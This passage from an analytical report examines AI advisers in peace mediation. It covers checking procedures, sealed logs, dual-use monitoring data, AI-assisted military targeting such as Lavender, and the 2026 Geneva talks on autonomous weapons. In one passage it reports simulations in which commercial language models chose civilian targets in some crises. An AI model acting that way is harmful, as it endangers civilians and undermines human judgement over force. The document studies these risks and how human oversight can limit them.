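A mediator's organisation can change what she sees and when, though it can't make her immune to these failures. The table applies seven procedures to the invented case.

| Procedure | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saving prompts and sources | The collection contains no road survey | Nothing, unless somebody reads the list |
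| Writing a human position first | The team's own line leaves the crossing open and the model's doesn't | A crossing that nobody on the team knows about |
| A second model or an adversarial reader | Contradictions, and questions nobody asked, such as how people leave the town | Facts missing from every document they have |
| Local expert review | The crossing itself | Towns where the team has no safe or honest contact |
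| A named approver | A line that nobody has checked | A mistake that the approver can't recognise |
| Disclosure to the parties | Errors that their own commanders can spot | Errors that neither side minds |
| Sealed logs | After the deaths, who knew what | Anything typed into a private phone |

Writing down a position before consulting the model helps guard against anchoring, because the team can compare the model's answer with its own. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance. The order may matter less for getting a good result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion. A mediator's written position also lets an inquiry see whether the model changed her mind.

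Checking the advice with a second model takes little effort, but the second model can easily repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model misses a dangerous road 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both search the same collection of sources and the road isn't in it, they will probably both miss it almost every time.

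The second model also shouldn't start from the first one's answer. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims can also make it disregard useful corrections. A sensible compromise is to give the second model the documents and the question, save its answer, and only then ask it to challenge the first model's answer. A human adversarial reader could do the same, and could also call people to check claims.

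Asking the model to explain its proposed line may help less than expected. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation such as "I placed the line along the ridge for visibility" sounds reasonable but gives the mediator nothing to check. A statement such as "I found no information on civilian roads in these four towns" is more useful because she can call people there to ask about the roads.

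Local review is the only procedure in the table that reliably brings in new facts. But a call from the mediation team can reveal where the line might run, and an armed group may punish the person who answered. The team can reduce this risk by asking about every road in a wide area, so that the question doesn't give away the proposal. It should also ask two people with different loyalties, since a local official may have his own reasons for wanting a road closed.

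A named approver can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent, if the organisation requires her signature but gives her no time to check the advice. Before she signs, she should have a one-page note that lists who checked the roads, which towns they couldn't reach, and any warning the software displayed. She also needs permission to delay the proposal. If the organisation denies her these things, it should bear most of the blame for a bad approval.

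### Disclosure and logs when talks are secret

Secrecy protects the negotiations as well as the negotiators. A prompt such as "Would the government accept the line if it kept the western hills?" reveals what the mediator thinks the government will concede. If the prompt leaked, the rebels could demand the rest of the valley. The parties might also stop speaking frankly to a mediator who records everything, and her staff might use their private phones instead, which would leave a worse record.

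That is a strong argument against publishing prompts during the talks, but a weaker one against telling the parties that a model had a part in the proposal. The mediator could say to both delegations at once, "A model proposed this line from military maps and earlier agreements, and we haven't confirmed the civilian roads." Each delegation would then know what to ask its commanders, and nobody's bottom line would be revealed. A label saying only that AI was involved would help them less. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their persuasive effect.

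Disclosing the use of AI carries risks. One of the humanitarian negotiators doubted that governments would be happy to learn that AI was being used to negotiate for them, and a party that already dislikes the line could use the model as an excuse to reject it. The mediator should still disclose, because both sides rely on her to be fair and neither can inspect her tool. A delegation has less duty to disclose how it prepared its own demands, just as it needn't show the other side its lawyers' notes. But if it presents a map as fact, it should say who verified the map.

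Logs can stay secret for longer. A useful log would include the prompt, the exact version of the model, the passages it retrieved, its answer and every later edit up to the mediator's proposal. The organisation could encrypt the log and give it to a custodian outside the mediation team. The parties would agree at the start on who may open it, for what reason (such as civilian deaths connected with a clause), and when the custodian must destroy it. Opening the log should never require the mediator's permission, since the inquiry may be about the mediator's conduct.

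The team could also give each party a cryptographic hash of the log every evening. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it would almost certainly change if the file did. The parties couldn't read the log from the hash, but they could later confirm that nobody had rewritten it. They couldn't confirm that it was complete, so the organisation would still need to ban other AI tools and make the approved one convenient enough for tired people to use.

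In the invented case, the custodian would open the log after the 30 deaths, and the inquiry could see whether the software's output had included a warning about missing road data and whether anyone had deleted it. That would be too late to prevent the deaths, so an organisation with time for only one procedure on the last night should telephone the town.

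## How tools for peace can serve war or one side

A prompt that helps a mediator look for a fair line can also help the rebels if it leaks. This is called dual use, where the same tool or dataset can serve peacemaking but also warfare or one side's advantage. Most documented cases come from ceasefire monitoring. No public case seems to show a party misusing an AI adviser in the talks themselves, so that risk is still hypothetical.

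### Estimating how far to push

A mediator wants to know the least each party will accept so that she can propose a settlement that gives both more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government and a rebel group are dividing something worth 100 points. The government needs at least 40 and the rebels at least 35, which leaves 25 to share. A mediator who knows both minimums could split the 25 evenly, giving the government 52.5 and the rebels 47.5. But if only the government knows the rebels' minimum, it can offer them 36 and keep 64.

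The government needs a much more accurate estimate of the rebels' threshold than the mediator does. Her proposal gives the rebels 12.5 points more than the estimated threshold, so it still works if the estimate is several points too low, but the government's offer of 36 fails if the true threshold is 37. Models have been worse at forecasting politics than logistics, so a government that trusted such an estimate could prolong a war over a single point.

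The government can also try to lower the rebels' threshold for accepting a deal. Their alternative is usually to keep fighting, so anything that makes fighting harder for them makes a bad deal more acceptable. If the government learns from an AI adviser that the rebels are holding out because one road still brings them fuel, it knows what to offer them and also what to bomb. Bargaining theory, which CSIS reviews in its drafting study, similarly treats war as a continuation of negotiation in which force plays a part.

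Open societies may be easier to exploit. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, said in the NPR report from KIOS that adversaries of the United States have an advantage "because we publish everything". A democracy that debates its peace terms in parliament gives the other side's model much more material than a closed state does, so two delegations with identical software could get estimates of very different quality.

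### Data that exposes people

Data about a conflict can be dangerous even when every item is public. In 2012, staff at the Carter Center, an American peace and health organisation, began logging the names, locations and weapons of Syrian rebel groups from YouTube videos. A single video could yield more than 70 data points. Fortune (2016) reports that a joint team with the data company Palantir later put information from at least 3,000 videos into Palantir's Gotham software. This information can help a mediator decide whom to invite to talks, but it could also help an air force choose targets. Although the videos were already online, the sorted data would save an attacker the work of compiling it.

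People who work for peace can also be exposed. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) ran an unarmed monitoring mission in Ukraine from 2014 to 2022. In 2018 the German broadcaster ARD reported that Russia's Federal Security Service had obtained internal documents from the mission, including dossiers on its staff. The dossiers reportedly covered monitors' telephone numbers, finances, taste in women and susceptibility to alcohol, according to RFE/RL's *OSCE's Ukraine Observer Mission 'Concerned' About Reported Russian Spy Leak*.

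The mission didn't confirm the leak. Its deputy head, Alexander Hug, said it didn't collect personal and financial information about its staff, according to Hromadske's *OSCE's Alexander Hug Responds to Alleged Spy Leak*. The Atlantic Council opinion article *Russia has no place in the OSCE special monitoring mission in Ukraine* repeats ARD's allegation that Russian mission members had gathered the details about their colleagues. If that is right, the details may never have been in a mission database, in which case better database security wouldn't have protected anyone.

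An accusation of spying can do harm even if no data leaked. In April 2022, authorities in Russian-held eastern Ukraine seized three Ukrainian employees of the mission. Two received 13-year sentences for alleged treason, according to The Moscow Times' *OSCE Official Gets Jail Term for Spying in Russian-Held Ukraine* (2024). The third, Vadym Golda, received 14 years for allegedly gathering data about industrial sites that missiles later hit. Coynash (2024), in *Russia 'sentences' OSCE Monitoring Mission official to 14 years*, calls the charges absurd. She reports that the local Russian-installed leader claimed, without offering proof, that Ukraine's army had access to the mission's cameras and could use them to direct fire. A mission that can prove where its data went can better answer such claims, though the proof may not sway a court like the one that sentenced Golda.

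Dialogue transcripts carry a similar risk. Suppose a participant in an anonymous online dialogue mentions her village, her work as a midwife and a brother who died at a checkpoint. Software could search thousands of transcripts for that combination in seconds, and anyone from the village could then name her. Even the missing road survey in the invented case is dual use. The mediator could have learned from it that the town had only one crossing, and a commander could use the same fact to trap the people inside.

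### Calling one side's terms a compromise

A delegation can get a slanted proposal from a model without telling it anything false. If the model proposes the midpoint between the two sides' stated positions, a side can gain by asking for more. Suppose a government and a rebel group dispute a valley of 100 km², and the government offers the rebels none of it. The midpoint gives the rebels 30 km² if they claim 60 km², but 50 km² if they claim the whole valley.

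One side can also make its demand look moderate by choosing the range of options. If the rebels ask a model for three drafts in which they keep 50, 60 and 70 km², the draft with 60 becomes the "moderate" one. They can then show the mediator only that draft, labelled as moderate by the model.

A delegation does harm when it hides that it asked a model for favourable terms. Asking isn't a problem in itself, and both Dmitriev and CSIS have openly recommended it. A mediator who suspects a hidden request could ask to see the prompt, or give the model the same documents with the parties' names swapped. If the "fair" line moves when only the names have changed, the model is slanted. The swap wouldn't reveal a slant in the documents, so the mediator also needs to know who chose them.

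### Who pays for the tools

The supplier or its funders might also have an interest in the result. The CSIS Futures Lab built the peace agreement simulator and ran the drafting experiment. According to the NPR report from KIOS, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funded the lab's experiments with AI on questions of war and peace. The lab's own page, CSIS's *Futures Lab*, lists ten supporters. They include two other Pentagon agencies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but not that office. Lockheed Martin, General Atomics, Meta, Scale AI, the UN's migration agency, the US Agency for International Development and the Carnegie Corporation of New York are also listed.

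The drafting study ran on Donovan, a software platform from Scale AI, which also supports the lab. CSIS writes at the end of the study that general support to the institution made the work possible and that "no direct sponsorship contributed to this report". Both can be true, because a lab can take money for its programme without taking any for a particular report.

The ties are a good reason to ask about bias, but they don't show that the drafts were biased. Nobody seems to have studied whether funding changes such tools' advice. An American arms manufacturer would hardly have wanted the defence pact between Ukraine and Russia, and the researchers disclosed the prompt that removed it. Independent researchers could look for a hidden effect by running the published prompts and the same documents on another company's platform and comparing the drafts.

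Funding is more likely to influence which questions a lab asks and which tools it builds, and comparing drafts would not reveal that influence. In September 2026 the Futures Lab published an article on a possible energy truce in Ukraine, and in November it published one on American military options in Iran. The two kinds of work require overlapping skills, and the lab does both openly. Institutions other than CSIS also take corporate money. *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification* (Grand-Clément, 2022), a UN institute's report, lists Microsoft among its sponsors, alongside the German, Dutch and Swiss governments.

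For a mediator, the appearance of bias may matter almost as much as bias itself. Russia could refuse a simulator from a lab with Pentagon funding even if every score in it were accurate. A mediator who wants to use such a simulator should disclose the funding before a delegation finds it on the lab's website.

### Buying time to rearm

A party that doesn't want peace may still want talks, because talks can delay an offensive or new sanctions. In a hypothetical case, a rebel group's AI adviser predicts that the government will walk out after three sessions without progress. The rebels therefore make a small concession at every third session, first on prisoner lists and then on the agenda, until a weapons shipment arrives. Each concession is real, so the mediator has no false statement to expose.

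Delegations stalled talks long before AI, but language models make stalling easier. A delegation of three people could answer a two-page proposal with a 40-page redraft the next morning, and the other side's lawyers would need days to read it. A mediator who measures progress by the amount of text might think the talks were going well, so she would do better to count things that someone can verify, such as how many prisoners have gone home.

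The fear of rearmament is prominent in the debate about Ukraine. The CSIS drafting study warns that Russia might use a pause to rebuild its forces and resume the war. CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* recommends automatic sanctions if Russia violates a ceasefire, and wants Western states to keep training and equipping Ukraine's forces during the truce. This military support is a sensible precaution from Kyiv's point of view, but Moscow would probably call it rearmament under cover of a ceasefire. Asia Times points out that a party could also use a truce to spy or prepare cyber-attacks without alerting conventional monitors.

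### Ceasefire monitoring

Sensors that monitor a ceasefire are the hardest case, because making them more accurate makes them more useful for both peace and war. Monitors need to know where a gun was and when it fired to say who broke a truce, and an enemy battery needs the same information to fire back.

Egeland and Dando's *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* (2025) proposes geophysical sensing for a future monitoring mission. The sensors would pick up small vibrations in the ground and air, and could detect explosions across the whole conflict zone. Armies already use related technology. NATO's *UAS Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection* (2026) describes Ukrainian networks that combine sound and AI to locate Russian artillery up to 25 km away and track low-flying drones. One of them, Sky Fortress, has about 14,000 sensors. According to Petrov's *Ukraine conflict*,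 it comes from a non-governmental organisation and serves Ukraine's air defence.

Hala Systems, a company whose software has supported ceasefire monitoring in Yemen and Ukraine, began with a warning system for Syrian civilians. It put sensors on buildings such as hospitals, and volunteers reported aircraft through an app. According to AWS's *Hala Systems and protecting civilians in conflict zones with AI*, people got an average of eight minutes' warning before an airstrike, and Hala's head of product says this reduced casualties by 20 to 30%. The casualty figure is the company's own, published on its cloud supplier's website, but eight minutes is enough time to reach a cellar. Million Lives Club's *Sentry* presents the same system as a tool for protecting civilians, supporting accountability and monitoring ceasefires.

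Hala also works in national security and defence, according to Verve Ventures, and its head of product told AWS, "We work mostly with NATO countries." There seems to be no public evidence that it has passed monitoring data to anyone for targeting. But an aircraft report that warns a family to take shelter could also help an air-defence crew, and the list of volunteers who report aircraft would interest the air force they were watching. Russia would probably not accept such a company as a neutral monitor in Ukraine without strict limits on who sees its data.

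The American centre in southern Israel that oversees the Gaza ceasefire is an example of how close peaceful and military uses of technology can be. Responsible Statecraft's *In new peace, US firms will help Israel spy on and target Gazans* reports that a seating chart there included a representative for Maven, the Palantir platform that the US military uses to analyse battlefield data, including for airstrikes. It also reports that presentations named Dataminr, a company that monitors social media. IMEMC relays a claim by unnamed diplomats that Palantir has a permanent desk at the centre. The Responsible Statecraft article argues that the companies' data is unlikely to stay in American hands. It infers this from earlier intelligence sharing with Israel and cites no document showing that it happens at the centre. The two companies didn't respond to Responsible Statecraft's questions.

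Monitoring can even help the parties fight better. Verjee, a researcher who drew on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former ceasefire monitors, argues that the OSCE mission's technology may have inadvertently improved the parties' military abilities. One plausible way is that crews learned something about jamming enemy drones by jamming the mission's. Coynash describes an incident in October 2018 in which somebody jammed and then brought down a mission drone after it had spotted a Russian convoy and a surface-to-air missile system.

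Russia's foreign ministry replied to criticism over that drone by saying the mission should have agreed its route in advance. Prior notice would make a flight look less like spying, but it would also let a party hide its weapons before the flight. In *Enabling Peace*, a report on monitoring a possible ceasefire in Ukraine, Kemp (2026) concludes from the mission's experience that the parties see little difference between monitoring and intelligence gathering. He thinks their consent to each type of technology is vital, and suggests that a party that rejects advanced sensors should accept more human monitors instead.

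Kemp also wants both sides to have equal access to the information. That is fair in principle, but live coordinates are more useful to the side with more guns. Monitors could reduce this danger by delaying or blurring what they share. A truck-mounted gun that drives at 30 km/h is 60 km away after two hours, so its old position is little use to the enemy. A delay wouldn't protect a depot or a hospital, which can't move. If monitors blurred a location to a one-kilometre square, their report would usually still show whether a shot came from inside a buffer zone 15 km wide.

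Blurring the details in reports can also cause harm. According to The Loop's *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, the old mission's reports were unclear about who was to blame, which let outside powers condemn only the side they already opposed. A reasonable compromise would be to warn civilians at once without saying where the threat was detected, send exact coordinates to independent investigators, and give the parties the full record once it has lost most of its military value.

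### Partisan advice and a shared model

A party may argue that its AI adviser can be as partisan as its lawyers, because only the mediator has a duty to be impartial. This seems right for bargaining, but it doesn't excuse lying about where a draft came from or using a list of the mediator's contacts to find and punish those people.

The argument also depends on each side having its own adviser. If both parties and the mediator use the same company's model, that company's servers may hold all three sets of confidential prompts. The model wouldn't normally repeat one customer's conversation to another, but a hacker, or a government with power over the company, could obtain all three sets at once.

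The rebels might be able to learn roughly what advice the government is receiving without stealing anything. They could give the model the government's public statements and ask it to advise the government. The government's private files and prompts would make the real advice different, so this works best against a delegation that relies on a general chatbot.

A shared model can also make one mistake look like agreement. If both delegations and the mediator ask it about the buffer line and get the same answer, those three answers amount to one opinion. The model also may not treat the parties alike, since the tests by CSIS and Scale AI found that advice varied with the country receiving it. Yasir Atalan of CSIS told NPR, in the report from KIOS, that institutions should assess these patterns and align models with their own approach. If each party did so, their models would differ more, which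 would reduce the shared error but also any common ground.

Common ground on each side's chances of winning could be valuable, because sides often keep fighting when both expect to win. As an invented example, suppose two sides are fighting over something worth 100 points, and each would lose 10 points by fighting on. The government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it wants at least 70 − 10 = 60. The rebels think they have a 60% chance, so they want at least 60 − 10 = 50. Together they want at least 110, so no deal is possible. If both accept a trusted model's estimate that the odds are 60 to 40 in the government's favour, their minimums fall to 50 and 30, which leaves 20 points to share.

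No published experiment seems to have tested what happens when real parties to a conflict rely on the same AI model. Sharing a model would give whoever controls it a great deal of power, because changing one forecast would move both sides' minimum terms at once. The mediator should therefore use a different model from the parties if she can, and have specialists check any forecast that both parties rely on.

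### Protecting the data

Separate custody means that nobody holds all the information. The people who run the ceasefire sensors should not have access to the mediator's notes on what each side might concede. The names of local contacts should be kept in a different file from what they said, though a trusted employee could still memorise a name. Kemp suggests that a centre in a third country could analyse monitoring data, with both parties able to add information and read it. He also recommends digital watermarks on images and a record of everyone who has handled the data, because a party might alter it to hide its own violations.

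Limits on how monitoring data may be used are hard to enforce. A ceasefire agreement can forbid the parties to use the data for targeting, but a party whose artillery battery comes under fire can rarely prove that the enemy learned its position from the monitors and not from a drone. Collecting less data is a stronger protection. Swissinfo reports that the researchers Aly Verjee and Valerie Sticher advise monitors to concentrate on violations that threaten the ceasefire instead of tracking every minor incident. The limits also need to bind suppliers because, as Kemp notes, companies may have to send their own experts to operate the equipment. The contract should bar suppliers from training models on the data or reusing it for defence customers.

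Letting the parties choose the tool together protects better against hidden bias. Each could send a technician to inspect the documents and try the name swap before the talks begin. But both sides would then know the tool's blind spots, including which roads the sensors don't cover. Everyone could also end up using the same model, so the mediator would still need an independent check.

If the mediation team runs the model on its own computers, the supplier doesn't see the prompts, but the computers can be seized. The court that sentenced Golda also ordered the confiscation of 43 of the OSCE mission's armoured vehicles, and a server in the same compound would have been just as easy to take. For talks about a war like that one, a server in a third country, reached over an encrypted connection, is probably safer than one near the front.

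Deleting files after the talks protects contacts from a later data theft, but it can also destroy evidence that an inquiry would need. The team can resolve most of this conflict by deleting contact lists and raw transcripts when the talks end, and leaving the sealed log, with names removed, with its custodian until the agreed date. It may need to keep records of ceasefire violations longer, since monitors use them to follow trends. Deleting a file also does not remove copies of it or change a model that somebody has already trained on it.

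The people who answer the team's phone calls are safest if the team never types their names. The mediator needs to know that the town has only one crossing and that two people confirmed this independently, but the team doesn't need to tell the AI adviser who they were.

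## What precedent the first uses set

Sooner or later a mediator will announce that an AI adviser helped write the terms of a settlement. She may only want to end one war, but other teams will notice how she checked the advice and what she told the parties. Many will copy her because that is easier than working out their own rules.

### How one use becomes normal practice

Suppose news of the deaths at the closed crossing takes a year to get out. Meanwhile, the ceasefire holds, the mediator's organisation publishes an article about its new tool, and a second organisation buys the tool for another war. When the second team's lawyer asks whether to tell the parties about it, a colleague replies that the first team didn't and nobody complained. By the third war, new staff learn the tool in their first week, and the organisation has stopped paying a ceasefire specialist to be on call. Using AI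 to draw buffer lines without disclosure has become normal practice, though nobody ever decided that it should.

Rivalry can speed this up. A delegation that thinks its opponent has an AI adviser has a reason to get one, even if it doubts the tool. There is no public evidence of this in peace talks yet, but a similar race is visible in weapons development. UNIAN describes Ukraine and Russia racing to build systems that shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. These systems may leave humans only formally involved. In August 2026 the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that a race toward more autonomous weapons was "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

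Contracts and training make a practice hard to drop. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists eight American defence initiatives from 2024 and 2025 that use, or probably use, language models to support decisions. One of them, Thunderforge, is a prototype for drafting operations plans. It was due to start in two regional commands, with a roadmap for extending it to all the others. Drinkall also ran 90 simulated crises with three ordinary commercial models, and each model chose civilian targets in some of them. The share of breaches ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%, depending on the model. These weren't the versions that suppliers adapt for the military, so the results don't show how Thunderforge behaves, but a buyer would want results of this kind before planning an expansion.

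The market for military planning tools overlaps with the market for peace tools. One model on Drinkall's list, Defense Llama, runs on Donovan, the platform that CSIS used for its drafting experiment. A foreign ministry with access to its defence ministry's licence might choose such a tool for ceasefire terms simply because it's available.

Publicity can then make the tools look better than they are. In a hypothetical example, ten mediation teams use an AI adviser, six with good results and four with bad. The teams publicise five of the successes and one of the failures, so an outsider sees a success rate of 83% when the true rate is 60%. Confidentiality makes this worse, because a team can cite it as a reason not to discuss a failure and still issue a press release about a success.

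People may even cite a precedent before anyone has established that it happened. Burkhalter's *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* (2026) reports that at a press conference in August 2026, the UN and the ICRC couldn't confirm whether anyone had ever used autonomous weapons against people. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike on their own are already present in a few conflict zones. Someone retelling this could easily say that the drones have already struck on their own. Claims about AI in peace talks could be exaggerated in the same way.

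### When practice becomes law

A practice can be common without becoming law. The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes international custom as "a general practice accepted as law". For a practice to become custom, states must follow it widely and consistently, and do so because they believe the law obliges or entitles them to. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*.

In 1969 the Court applied this test to a dispute over how to divide the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that custom required a line equally distant from the neighbouring coasts. The Court looked for practice that was "extensive and virtually uniform" and that included the states whose interests were most affected. It had about 15 examples of such lines, but nothing showed that the states had drawn them because they felt legally bound to. The Court therefore found no customary rule.

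A customary duty to disclose the use of AI advisers would require many states to disclose it regularly and to treat disclosure as a legal obligation. By that standard, 20 governments could use AI advisers for convenience without creating any law. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, the conduct of private bodies and armed groups doesn't count as practice for this purpose. The Commission also explained that secret conduct can't contribute until other states know about it. Much of the use of AI in peace talks would therefore contribute nothing to custom.

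But if a state knows about a practice and doesn't object when the situation calls for a reaction, others may treat its silence as acceptance. A government that dislikes undisclosed AI proposals should therefore say so when it discovers one.

Practice can acquire legal weight faster within a single treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, anyone interpreting a treaty must consider how the parties have since applied it, if their practice shows that they agree on its meaning. If two states let a joint commission use an AI adviser's map to settle every dispute about a buffer line for three years, a tribunal might well conclude that the map shows what they agreed.

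### AI in targeting

Armies already use AI systems, which they call decision support, that recommend actions and leave the decision to a person. The use closest to peace negotiation is choosing targets, where civilians may die if a person approves a wrong recommendation.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.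 *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, in the opinion newsletter Savage Minds, accuses the army of laziness in deferring to such systems, but outsiders can't see the approval records that would settle whether the accusation is true.

Israel also uses a system called the Gospel to process intelligence and generate targets. Ynet's *ברית מפתיעה*, an Israeli news report, says both the Gospel and the American system used against Iran were officially decision aids. It adds that the distinction between a machine's recommendation and an order to fire is becoming less clear as response times shrink.

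Less is public about Iran. The Washington Post reported that American forces used a chatbot from Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in 2026, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary. At that rate, a single reviewer would have had about 86 seconds to check each target, while 20 reviewers working around the clock would have had almost half an hour for each. The number of reviewers isn't public, and NV's summary doesn't give the number of targets that American forces struck. Burkhalter points out that reports of this kind don't rule out human control. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes more generally that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack.

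The American rules may also be changing. A Pentagon directive from 2023 requires human judgement in the use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. UNIAN reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but that the Pentagon hadn't published one by the end of September.

No court or army seems to have publicly punished anyone for a death in Gaza or Iran that an investigation traced to an AI recommendation. A UN special committee criticised Israel in November 2024 for AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight, but it had no power to discipline the officers involved.

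The Israeli army has acted faster when it could trace individual decisions. After its drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, it investigated, dismissed two officers and reprimanded others within days. No public evidence suggests that AI chose those targets. Suppliers can impose consequences too. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. That decision concerned surveillance, however, and did not provide compensation to anyone.

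The comparison with targeting has limits. A settlement takes longer to reach than a targeting decision, and both parties consent to it. Its text is usually public, while a target list stays secret, so a resident or a journalist can study the buffer line before anyone dies there. Unlike a strike, a bad line is also reversible, because the parties can move it.

In other ways, peace negotiation is harder to judge than military targeting. Under the law of war, an officer must distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions before an attack, but no comparable rule governs how a mediator must check a road. An army may make thousands of similar strikes and could measure its error rate, while a mediator may draw only one buffer line in her career. The parties consented to the line, but the people who used the crossing did not.

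### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted possible elements of a new agreement.

The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system that only recommends targets to an officer falls outside that definition. Critics could argue that an officer who approves every recommendation in seconds isn't really intervening, but the draft has no test for that.

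Several other clauses in the draft would suit an AI adviser. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states should test systems in realistic conditions, train the people who use them and limit automation bias. By July 2026 the experts' draft also required systems to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

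The experts' last session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, and the text lost many of these safeguards. According to NV's summary of The Washington Post's report, American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours on the draft in private. Each side had around ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had. The diplomats removed the requirement that systems be predictable and reliable, the reference to ethics, and the provision that people verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) adds that the final text no longer mentions explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons.

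The deleted provision on verifying targets was the most relevant to decision support, because it concerned a person checking what a machine had found. It still might not have applied to systems that only advise, since the document as a whole was about autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch notes that the final text still affirms the need for human control and judgement. Ireland and Norway also secured a sentence saying that people must judge what measures the law of war requires and then carry them out, according to *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a Korean campaigner's account in OhmyNews.

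The same account describes an argument over word order. Some states wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the final version has "the specific group of targets". Pakistan's delegate warned that the second wording could let a person approve only a profile, such as people in uniform, and leave the machine to choose whom to shoot. The distinction would also matter to a mediator, who could approve "a line along the ridge" without approving where it cuts the road.

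Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, defended Russia's position in Lenta.ru's *«Контроль невозможен»* (2026), saying the edits removed value judgements and brought the draft into line with existing humanitarian law. He asked how anyone could turn human dignity into specific treaty provisions. That is a reasonable question about the reference to ethics, but it doesn't explain the other cuts, because engineers can test whether a system is reliable.

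At a preparatory meeting the following week, Russia's delegate said that human control is important but that each state should decide on its form, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Less than three months later, Dmitriev told journalists that users must verify AI's results every time. A government can publicly recommend checking AI's results and still refuse to make it an obligation.

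### The November conference

The treaty's review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding protocol over 25 days in 2027. The United States proposed five more years of discussion, at ten days a year, leading to a non-binding report in 2031, according to OhmyNews' *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국* (2026). American diplomats argued that nobody had established a need for new prohibitions and that autonomous functions could reduce harm to civilians.

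The conference ran into Saturday morning. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last hours from the perspective of a group campaigning for a treaty. Under the text on the screen at about 2 a.m., states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By 3:30, "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed and "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate".

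States now have two years for this, and the experts may recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) lists Israel, the United States and Russia among the opponents of binding rules.

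Campaigners fear that practice will settle the question before states agree on rules. Ahead of the conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged states to act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice", according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also warned that the longer states waited, the harder it would be to establish safeguards, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

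Most governments say they want rules. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A similar resolution had won 164 votes in 2025, when the United States voted against it after supporting earlier versions. These votes are weak evidence of custom. A state that calls for talks on a new rule seems to accept that the rule doesn't exist yet, and some of the states most involved in developing the weapons voted no.

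### Rules for AI that only advises

Other international texts cover military AI in general, which can include decision support. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirms that international law applies to such AI, and it encourages states to discuss the risks.

The same two countries began a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. The United States launched a political declaration there that explicitly counts decision support as a military use of AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, under which people remain accountable for the use and effects of military AI. Support was weaker at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration and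 the United States and China did not.

| Text | Binding? | Covers AI that only advises? | Rules for peace negotiation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolution on military AI (2024) | No | Yes, in general terms | No |
| US political declaration (2023) | No | Yes, explicitly | No |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action (2024) | No | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Geneva experts' text on autonomous weapons (2026) | No | Probably not | No |
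| CMI's principles on AI in peacemaking | No | Yes | Yes, but only for CMI's own work |

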